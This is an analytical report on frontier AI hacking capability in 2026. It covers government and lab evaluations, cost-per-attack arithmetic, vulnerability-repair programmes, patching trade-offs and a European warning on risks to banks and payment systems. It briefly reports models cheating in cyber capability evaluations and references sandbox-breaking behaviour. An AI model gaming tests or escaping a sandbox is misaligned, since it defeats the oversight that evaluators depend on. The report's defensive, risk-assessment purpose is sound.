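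OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra is more alarming than Irregular's. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates a model "Critical", the company's top level of cyber risk, if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at that level. Irregular agrees that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two companies evidently mean different things by "hardened", so any claim that a model can break hardened systems depends heavily on whose definition is used.

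Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. That is sensible advice for anyone using a method like FAIR, because attempts have probably become more frequent and more likely to succeed since then, so old inputs would make the risk estimate too low.

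### The April announcement

The alarm among governments and central banks began with an earlier and weaker model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, announced it on 7 April 2026, along with Project Glasswing, a programme to secure critical software with the model. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, its stated reason was that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

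Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for nearly three decades. The Indian Express' *Why, after warning over Mythos risk, Anthropic has launched a version* reports that Anthropic feared even people without deep technical knowledge could use the model to find weaknesses in critical systems. At the time of the announcement, 99% of the flaws were unpatched, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. A public release would have let attackers look for the same flaws before nearly all of them were fixed, so Anthropic first gave access to selected organisations to let them begin repairs.

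Anthropic says that the model's hacking skill emerged from general progress in code and reasoning. This is plausible, since understanding why a program fails helps a programmer make it fail on purpose. *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), adds another reason. Each stage of an attack produces error messages or other output that shows whether it worked, and models learn fastest from that kind of feedback.

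If hacking skill does come from general progress, a company can't easily make a model much better at programming without also making it better at hacking. Its competitors will also develop models with similar hacking skill, whether or not they are trying to. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out within weeks of Mythos Preview and performed about as well on several tests.

Some security experts doubted Anthropic's account. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, called it a marketing stunt. The main dispute was whether older models could already do most of what Mythos Preview did. If they could, keeping it from the public would protect very little.

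### How the Institute measured it

AISI tested Mythos Preview in two ways. The simpler test used 95 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a planted vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The tasks fall into four tiers, based on the experience a person would normally need to solve them. The lowest tier calls for a technical background but little knowledge of security. The apprentice tier calls for one to three years of security experience, the practitioner tier for three to ten, and the expert tier for more than ten.

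Before April 2025, no model could complete any expert task. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Aldasoro and colleagues put Mythos Preview slightly lower, at 68.6%, and GPT-5.5 at 71.4%. The 2.8-point gap between the two models is too small to mean much, because it is less than the value of a single expert task. A 70-task subset of the 95-task suite contains eight expert tasks, so the full suite has at most 33, and each is worth at least three percentage points.

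A capture-the-flag task tests one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to link many steps together. To test whether AI models can do this, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines (Folkerts et al., *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios*, 2026). The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

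Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which simulates industrial equipment.

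The jump looked so sudden partly because the test is a long chain of steps. Suppose each step has the same chance q of success and one failure ends the attempt. The model then completes all 32 steps with probability q³². If q is 90%, it finishes about 3% of the time. At 96.3% it finishes 30% of the time, and at 98.4% it finishes 60% of the time. The steps in the real test are not equally hard, and a model can often recover from a mistake, but a modest gain in reliability at each step can still greatly increase how often the model finishes.

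AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly threefold growth a year. By February 2026 it had revised its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

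By May the measure had almost stopped being useful. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI had limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a unit of text, usually a short word or part of one). AISI could tell that the model's ability exceeded what the tasks could measure, but not by how much.

These tests could also overstate what models can do. The Last Ones has planted flaws, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attack starts with access to the network. In April AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own. In July AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which may have inflated some scores. The objection about planted flaws does not apply to Zero Energy, and the one about weak defences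 applies only partly, but Zero Energy also has no human defenders.

### What an attempt costs, and what a success costs

In the BIS bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack would use about 100 million tokens. At the prices of the time, that would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview. The range is wide because companies charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. The same attack would cost about a fifth as much on GPT-5.5 and similar models, and $50 to $100 on the cheapest models.

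These are prices for an attempt, which may fail. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, an attacker who keeps trying will need 1/p attempts on average. Therefore

expected cost per success = c / p.

With a 30% success rate, Mythos Preview would need about 3.3 attempts on average, so a success would cost roughly $17,000 to $33,000. An attacker who wanted at least a 95% chance of one success would need to budget for nine attempts, or $45,000 to $90,000.

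| Model | Test | Successes | Cost per attempt | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | $5,000–$10,000 | $16,700–$33,300 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | $5,000–$10,000 | $8,300–$16,700 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | $1,000–$2,000 | $3,300–$6,700 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | $429 | $429 |
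| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | $168 | $168 |

The costs per attempt in the first three rows come from the BIS estimate, and those in the last two are the medians from AISI's runs. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so even at $5,000 per attempt, the cost per success could be less than $8,000 or as much as $75,000.

The BIS figures are also probably much too high. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, whereas the BIS method gives $1,000 to $2,000 for the similar Opus 4.8. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, a cheap Chinese model, AISI's figure is $1.19. AISI's figures are probably lower because a model working on a long task rereads the same material at every step, and AI companies give large discounts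 for repeated text. If Mythos Preview costs five times as much as Opus, as the BIS assumes, an attempt would cost about $425 and a success about $1,400. The fall to $168 on a harder test would still be steep, but much less so than the table suggests.

List prices have fallen as well. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, which succeeded Mythos Preview in June, cost less than half as much per token. Mythos 5.2, released in November, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, a fifth less than Mythos 5, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. A 100-million-token attempt would now cost less than $2,000 to $4,000 by the BIS's method.

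An attacker could use a cheaper model and try more often, but this works only if the model has some chance of succeeding on each attempt. At $100 per attempt, it would need to succeed about once in 167 attempts to match the lower BIS-based figure for Mythos Preview, $16,700 per success. A model that lacks a skill needed for step 15 will usually get stuck there every time, and more attempts then add to the cost without producing a success.

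The risk also depends on whether the attacker cares who the victim is. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of attempts across many companies because it always breaks into one company in ten and never into the other nine. A criminal who will rob anyone can try ten companies once each and expect one success. If a government wants to black out a particular power company, there is a 90% chance that the model can't break in, however many times it tries. Cheap attempts therefore help ransomware gangs more than they help saboteurs.

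Shared software lowers an attacker's cost per target. Suppose an attacker spends $20,000 on attempts before one succeeds against the payment program that a hundred banks use, and then $500 adapting the attack to each bank. Attacking only the first bank costs $20,500, but attacking all hundred costs an average of $700 per bank. The cost per success on a single test network doesn't measure this saving, which matters most for systemic risk.

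All these figures cover only computing costs. An attacker also has to get into the network, get around the model's safeguards, avoid being caught and turn the access into money. A human specialist charging $150 an hour would cost $3,000 for the 20 hours that The Last Ones is meant to take, so at the BIS's prices Mythos Preview offered no real saving. The model's greater advantage is scale, because an attacker can run a thousand copies at once and there aren't a thousand such specialists for hire.

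### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding flaws and writing exploits for them. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found good support for the claim about exploits, but not for the one about finding flaws.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines the results of about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. According to the review, some people saw no difference between the two models because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, or at tests that were too easy to distinguish them.

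Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. The increase may partly reflect the model's greater ability to find flaws, but the organisations had also started searching much harder, with up to $100 million in free use of the model from Anthropic. Separating the two effects would require giving an older model the same budget and the same code.

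The nearest thing to such a comparison came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its developers had already searched its code with several AI tools when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that small models that anyone can download could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. That is weaker evidence, because recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

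Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but so were earlier models. Its clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious, which matter a lot because a human has to check each report. In one test by the security company XBOW, however, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

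Later models have added to the evidence that AI is getting better at finding vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in an Anthropic test, compared with 81.3% for the company's Opus 5.5. However, a model may have read about known vulnerabilities in training. OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by building one of its exploitation tests from flaws dated June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on that test, after scoring 100% on an older public one, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of the gap may exist because the newer flaws were harder, but a perfect score on old flaws is clearly weak evidence of how well a model can exploit new ones.

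Mozilla's experience with its Firefox browser is more convincing because its engineers were looking for flaws nobody had reported. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. He did not say whether the two searches cost the same, so more spending could again account for part of the gain.

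The gain in exploitation may matter more for systemic risk than any gain in finding flaws. Organisations already have many known flaws that they haven't repaired, often because nobody has shown that an attacker could use them. A model that can quickly write a working exploit makes many of those flaws dangerous, even if it finds no new ones.

### How long before anyone can download it

Anthropic and OpenAI can refuse dangerous requests and ban customers who make them. Nobody can do this reliably with an open-weight model, because anyone can download it, run it and remove its safeguards, and its maker can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up with these companies' models.

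Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. In July, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2, was released in June and matched closed models from February on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI places less weight on the second comparison because it has only a few ranges. But long attacks resemble real intrusions more closely, so the upper end of AISI's estimate is probably more relevant.

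Six to seven months before mid-October 2026 is mid-March to mid-April. Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April, so the estimate doesn't show whether open-weight models had reached its level by October. A few weeks matter more than they normally would because the best closed models improved so sharply in April. AISI also cautioned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump. They might take longer than usual to match a model that was seven months ahead of the trend.

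Haigh expects open-weight models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. If he is right, criminals will be able to run a model like the winner of the Zero Energy test on their own computers, without an AI company monitoring them, before many organisations have finished their next annual security review. Half a year is plenty of time to install existing patches, but very little time to find the flaws in old software, write new patches and replace the systems that nobody can patch.

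## Project Glasswing and the race to repair software

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's attempt to use that time. Its partners use the company's Mythos models to search their own software for flaws to repair. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026). Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a later expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, with a focus on power, water, healthcare and communications. The ESRB notes that US export controls had interrupted the programme by July.

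Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. It gives no total for repairs, though Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox.

The open-source side of Project Glasswing is better documented. Anthropic scans this code itself and had covered more than 1,000 projects by May. The model lists suspected flaws, and outside security firms try to reproduce them. Confirmed flaws go to the people who maintain the code, who are often volunteers. Some maintainers also ask for the unchecked reports. The table compares the May figures with the latest ones from Anthropic (2026). Some of the May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which copied them from Anthropic's public count.

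| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

About one reported flaw in eight has a patch. Many of the reports are recent, so that ratio is a little unfair to the maintainers. But even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, six in ten of those flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later. The real share could be somewhat lower, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, or higher, because some of the patches must belong to later reports. A flaw counts as patched once the maintainers release a fix, and Anthropic doesn't count how many users have installed it.

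Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck thinks even the dashboard's count of 629 fixes is too high. Anthropic also publishes a ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report, which listed only 217 as fixed in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). In September, Garrity had found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026), so the ledger gained 15 fixes over the autumn while the dashboard gained 208. Anthropic may just be slow to update the ledger, but for now outsiders can't verify most of the repairs.

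Assessments of the reports' quality also differ. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The lead developer of curl, the data-transfer program, reviewed 34 of Anthropic's reports and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. These figures can all be correct, because a security firm checks whether the bug is real, while a maintainer also asks whether an attacker could reach it in normal use of the program. The maintainer's assessment is therefore the better guide to how much danger a repair removes.

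Human checking has been the slowest step for Anthropic, so in October it launched a free service that skips that step. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that maintainers who sign up get the model's findings directly and have to check them themselves. In a trial, testers judged only one of 97 serious findings invalid, a much better result than curl's. Still, the service moves work onto maintainers who were already short of time, and some had asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

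OpenAI's counterpart, Daybreak, puts more emphasis on repair. It began in May and gives vetted defenders access to OpenAI's hacking-capable models and to Codex Security, a tool that finds flaws and writes patches. By late June the tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic check counted more than 500,000 as fixed. These totals are far higher than Glasswing's 629, but they include findings of every kind, and a company can change its own code without waiting for a volunteer.

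For open-source projects, OpenAI funds researchers who check the findings and help write the patches before maintainers see them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the first week. This approach is slower than emailing bug reports in bulk, but it adds people at the stage where they are scarce.

### The life of one flaw

A vulnerability normally goes through five stages. Someone discovers it and reports it privately to the software's maker, the maker writes a patch, and users test the patch and install it. A flaw in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, went through these stages in the second half of 2026.

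PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying fault since 2024, but nobody could see how to exploit it. On 30 July the security firm Calif began examining the code with GPT-5.6 Sol as part of OpenAI's programme. By 11 August Calif had found a way to exploit the fault, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) recounts. The repair required major changes to PHP's core, so the patch did not come out until 21 October, 71 days later. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that PHP had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. It adds that 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions, so their owners had to upgrade to a newer version to get the patch.

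Attackers needed much less time. Some details leaked on 20 October, and the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the official announcement. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED and the Guardian, says there were tens of thousands more in the first 45 minutes after the announcement, and eventually millions. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution. It is unclear how many attempts succeeded. The PHP Foundation said it had seen no successful attack, but Amazon's security team described broad exploitation. Attackers had to know the exact version and build of PHP on each server, which probably limited the damage.

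AI shortened the first stage for the defenders here, since a fault that had seemed harmless for two years became a working attack within two weeks. It also helps attackers write and run exploits faster, which is their equivalent of the last three stages. The defenders still had to change PHP's core without breaking the extensions other people had built on it. AI can help with this too. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing them. But those customers then have to do more of the testing themselves.

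### Ninety days

By convention, a researcher who finds a flaw tells only the software's maker and publishes the details after 90 days, or around 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. The 90 days give the maker time to write the patch, and the 45 days give users time to install it. The deadline also discourages the maker from ignoring the report.

The convention works well if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. If there is a 1% chance each week that an attacker finds it independently, the chance that one finds it within 13 weeks is about 12%. If AI raises the weekly chance to 10%, the 13-week chance rises to about 75%.

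Independent rediscovery seems to have become common. OpenAI's researchers found the PHP flaw on the same day as Calif, and the security company Wiz found it separately. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have several times seen a researcher find a flaw that AI tools had already identified. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that they now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Leaks also shorten the time before disclosure. In November Calif published a serious flaw in Java early because word had got out, and Hackaday notes that the fixes followed the same afternoon.

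*OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes the researcher Himanshu Anand calling the 90-day disclosure policy "dead". He is right that it no longer offers much secrecy. But a shorter deadline wouldn't have given PHP's maintainers a patch any sooner, and publishing the flaw without a patch would have left every site with only workarounds.

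Anand also claimed that AI can turn a patch into a working exploit in 30 minutes, by comparing the code before and after the repair. The ESRB is less precise but says current models can reportedly do it in well under a day. It warns of "unpatchable" windows, in which an organisation would have to develop, test and install a patch faster than attackers can work backwards from it. If users need D days to test and install a patch and attackers need E days to build an exploit from it, then

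days of exposure = D − E, whenever D is larger than E.

SANS, a security training organisation, passes on a suggestion that firms should patch their critical applications within seven days. That would be quick for a bank, but if E is one day, the bank would still be exposed for six days.

The evidence that E can be small is stronger than the evidence for its typical value. Google and its incident-response arm, Mandiant, found at least one operation in which AI turns a new patch into an attack without human involvement. But Mandiant's figure for the average time from patch to exploitation had already fallen from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023, when AI models were of little help with such work. Faster patching also can't stop attacks that begin before a patch exists. A suspected Chinese espionage group used a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before a patch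 was available.

A system in an "unpatchable" window can sometimes still be defended. Cloudflare began blocking known forms of the PHP attack nine hours before the announcement, and administrators could avoid the Java flaw by switching off one feature. Such measures allow time for testing if someone has worked them out in advance.

### More flaws, but not many more known attacks

Security fixes have risen sharply since April. Aldasoro and colleagues report that Firefox's monthly total jumped sixfold after the announcement of Mythos Preview. In November, Firefox 160 fixed almost 100 catalogued flaws. One catalogue entry may cover several bugs, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier totals and doesn't show whether Firefox is running out of bugs to fix. Microsoft's increase was larger, from about 100 vulnerabilities fixed a month in 2025 to more than 1,400 in October 2026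 and nearly 1,100 in November.

The bulletin by Aldasoro and colleagues also counts entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities (CVEs). Critical entries, which score at least 9 out of 10 for severity, averaged about seven a day in 2018–21 and ten a day in 2022–25. Between 1 April and 18 May 2026 they reached almost 20 a day.

Several things besides AI could have contributed. There is more software than before, and more people look for flaws in it. The last period is only seven weeks long and began six days before Anthropic announced its model. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) explains that NIST, the American standards agency that adds detail to the catalogue, analysed over 42,000 entries in 2025 and then stopped trying to cover them all. If some critical flaws now go without a score, the recent figure is too low. By mid-November the catalogue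 had gained roughly 95,000 entries for the year, but that total includes flaws of every severity, so it can't be used to update the critical series.

The number of flaws found mainly reflects how hard people are searching, and attacks have not risen in proportion. Of the 95,000 entries, only about 200 were on the list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. *VulnCheck's State of Exploitation Report with Patrick Garrity* (Bressers, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's own count of exploited vulnerabilities did not grow year over year in the first half of 2026. This is good evidence against the idea that AI had already set off a wave of new attacks by the summer. It is weaker evidence about the autumn, when the models were stronger. The counts also leave out attacks that nobody has noticed, and they don't show how many victims were attacked through each flaw.

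### When everything is urgent

Banks and other large organisations rank software flaws by their severity, the likelihood of an attack and the harm it would do, then fix the highest-ranked first rather than trying to install every patch at once. This works as long as only a few flaws are high priority.

A bank that can test and install 20 urgent patches a month but receives 60 would have a backlog of 480 after a year. Ranking them also takes time, because someone has to work out how each flaw affects the bank's own systems. Claude rates nine in ten findings as high or critical, so its ratings give the bank little help in choosing which to patch first.

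The ESRB warns that AI can chain minor flaws into a serious attack, so lower-ranked flaws aren't safe to ignore. For example, one flaw might reveal a user's name, and another might let that user read a file containing a password. A hundred minor flaws make 4,950 possible pairs. Nearly all will be useless, but checking them with a model costs far less than paying a person to do it.

For now, a bank can start with the flaws that attackers are already using, which are few enough to manage. Hackaday notes that CISA had added only 26 Microsoft vulnerabilities to its list of exploited flaws by late October, out of more than 4,000 that year. But CISA lists a flaw only after someone has been attacked, so this method protects later victims better than the first. If attackers can reach a hundred banks in the same afternoon, there may be little time between the first attack and the rest.

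The bank also has to decide how long to test a patch before installing it. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a $5 million outage, and ten days of testing would cut that chance to 0.2%. Testing then saves $90,000 on average. If each day of delay carries a 0.1% chance of a $5 million break-in, waiting ten days costs about $50,000 on average, and the bank should test. If AI raises the daily chance to 0.5%, waiting costs about $245,000, and the bank should install the patch immediately.

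A bad patch can itself cause an outage. In April, a Windows security update could send the servers that control logins into a loop of restarts, and Microsoft had to issue an emergency repair. The bank's calculation also leaves out the chance that every bank installs the same faulty patch on the same day, so faster patching can be right for each bank and still make simultaneous outages across banks more likely.

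Security agencies nevertheless favour fast patching. On 22 June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged leaders to patch faster and reduce their attack surface, the parts of a system an outsider can reach. Britain's NCSC issued an emergency advisory before the PHP patch was released, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026) reports that the authorities told organisations to prepare to patch immediately.

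The advice about attack surface is probably the more useful half, because it avoids the dilemma over testing patches. Closing off code that outsiders don't need protects against all the flaws in it, including undiscovered ones. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic showed the OpenSSH developers code that anyone could reach before logging in. The developers changed the program so that users who haven't logged in can no longer reach about a fifth of its code.

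### Attackers or defenders?

Aldasoro and colleagues think AI may favour attackers even if both sides adopt it equally fast, because a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. The ESRB agrees for the short and medium term. Defenders, unlike attackers, have to test changes, wait for suppliers and work with old systems.

Suppose a bank's software contains 100 flaws, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding any given one. The attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If the defenders remove 90 of the flaws, the attacker's chance is still

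1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

They have to remove 99 to get it down to 10%. Most of the benefit of a clean-up like Glasswing therefore comes near the end, and the open-source part is far from finished.

This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that attackers and defenders search independently. If they use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws. A defender who scans first removes the flaws an attacker would have found, and the rest are harder to find. The frequent rediscoveries that undermine the 90-day convention are therefore encouraging for Glasswing. Repairs also last, so an attacker who relied on a flaw has to start again once it is fixed. Defenders can also scan new code before they release it. The ESRB expects the technology to favour defenders in the long run, because previous technological shifts have done so.

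How long repairing software takes depends on whether defenders eventually run out of flaws to find. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. One scan is therefore probably not enough, and defenders may have to scan again with each new model. Repairs also don't help until users install them.

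### Who pays for shared repairs

Aldasoro and colleagues add an economic reason to expect too few repairs. When many firms use the same code, the firm that finds a flaw in it bears the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose searching a program that a hundred banks share would cost $300,000 and reduce each bank's expected losses by $20,000. Together the banks would gain $2 million, but no bank has reason to pay for the search alone, and each would prefer that another did. In general, if a search costs c and is worth b to each of n banks, it is worthwhile whenever c is less than nb, but a bank acting alone will search only if c is less than b. They propose that authorities and firms coordinate their scanning and share what they find.

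AI greatly reduces c, the cost of the search. If the search costs $10,000, every bank has reason to do it, but a hundred banks may then spend $1 million between them to find the same flaw and send the same maintainer a hundred reports. The shortage moves from discovery to repair. The old reasoning still applies to repair, because the maintainer does the work and the banks get the benefit.

AI companies have begun to fund software repair. Atlantic Council (2026) cites $12.5 million in grants from seven companies and company divisions, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to help maintainers sort through reports and fix flaws. TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic later committed another $35 million in credits to open-source security. The largest sum is for OpenAI's $1 billion *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which provides subsidised models, training and support to those who protect essential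 services. Credits and subsidised models make each maintainer more productive, but they don't pay salaries, and a project like PHP would probably gain more from a second full-time employee.

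## The European Systemic Risk Board's warning about banks and payments

Banks run much of the software that Project Glasswing is trying to repair, and they usually have to wait for others to repair it. On 25 June 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) adopted a formal warning about what could happen if attackers exploit flaws in that software before they are fixed. It published the warning on 7 July, with a report explaining its reasoning. Together, the two documents are the fullest official case that AI-enabled hacking could harm the whole financial system.

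When the ESRB issues a warning, it asks its members, which include central banks and financial supervisors, to use their own powers, since it can't give orders to banks itself. The *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) also commits the board to reassessing the danger every quarter. The EU's supervisory agencies for banking, insurance and markets publicly supported the warning, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow.

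### The argument and its premises

The ESRB's reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. Advanced attacks on finance used to be rare and costly, and they seldom happened at the same time.
2. AI models make such attacks cheaper, faster and easier to coordinate.
3. Banks use much the same technology and suppliers, so one flaw can expose many of them.
4. Payment, clearing and settlement systems have few substitutes, so nobody can easily take over their work when they fail.
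5. People who can't make payments, or who see one failure after another, may lose trust and move their money.

The European Systemic Risk Board concludes that a technical failure could grow into a financial crisis. Financial market infrastructures are the shared systems that clear and settle trades. Clearing means working out who owes what to whom, and settlement means handing over the money and the securities.

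The argument does not need all of its premises, since either cheap attacks or shared software can cause many failures at once, as in the earlier hundred-bank example. But if other firms could easily take over the failed firms' services and customers stayed calm, simultaneous failures would be expensive without endangering the financial system.

The premise about the past is only partly right. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, according to the EU's supervisory agencies (ESAs, 2026). ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* puts the share related to cybersecurity at only 10%, or about 340 incidents. That is nearly one a day, so some of them must have overlapped. They were still rare for any one firm, at an average of about one every 55 years. Several firms may have reported the same failure at a shared supplier, so the number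 of separate attacks was probably lower.

The financial system was protected mainly because most incidents did little damage. Two-thirds of major incidents caused little or no disruption to clients and transactions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Almost a third began with a failure at another company, which gives some support to the premise about shared suppliers, but most started inside the firm that reported them.

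### From systematic to systemic

The ESRB distinguishes systematic risk from systemic risk. It uses "systematic" for the risk that many financial firms come under attack independently of one another. The risk becomes systemic when the attacks together do enough harm to impair the financial system, so the same attacks could involve both. Investors use "systematic risk" differently, to mean the part of a portfolio's risk that diversification can't remove.

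The ESRB doesn't say how many firms have to fail before the risk becomes systemic. The answer depends largely on spare capacity. Suppose 100 banks of equal size process payments, and each can handle 5% more than its usual work. If k banks fail, the rest can cover for them as long as

k / (100 − k) ≤ 0.05,

which holds for four failures but not for five. If each bank has an independent 1% chance of an outage in a given week, five or more fail together about once every five and a half years. At 3%, it happens about once every five and a half weeks. A fairly modest rise in successful attacks might therefore be enough to turn systematic risk into systemic risk.

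Real banks have less margin than this because customers can't open an account elsewhere in an afternoon. For a settlement system with no substitute, k only has to reach one, which is why the ESRB considers financial market infrastructures particularly vulnerable.

### Three hypothetical crises

The report ends with three scenarios, in order of severity. The ESRB offers them as illustrations and gives no probability for any of them.

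In the mildest scenario, criminals use AI models against smaller banks, non-bank financial firms and crypto companies. Most of the banks suffer minor losses, and the authorities have to step in at only one failing bank. Several crypto companies lose huge amounts of data, and some go bankrupt. The attackers are only loosely connected and their targets are unrelated, but depositors spread the damage by moving their money from small banks to large ones in case their own bank is next. Rating agencies then downgrade the small banks, which raises their borrowing costs and drives away more money.

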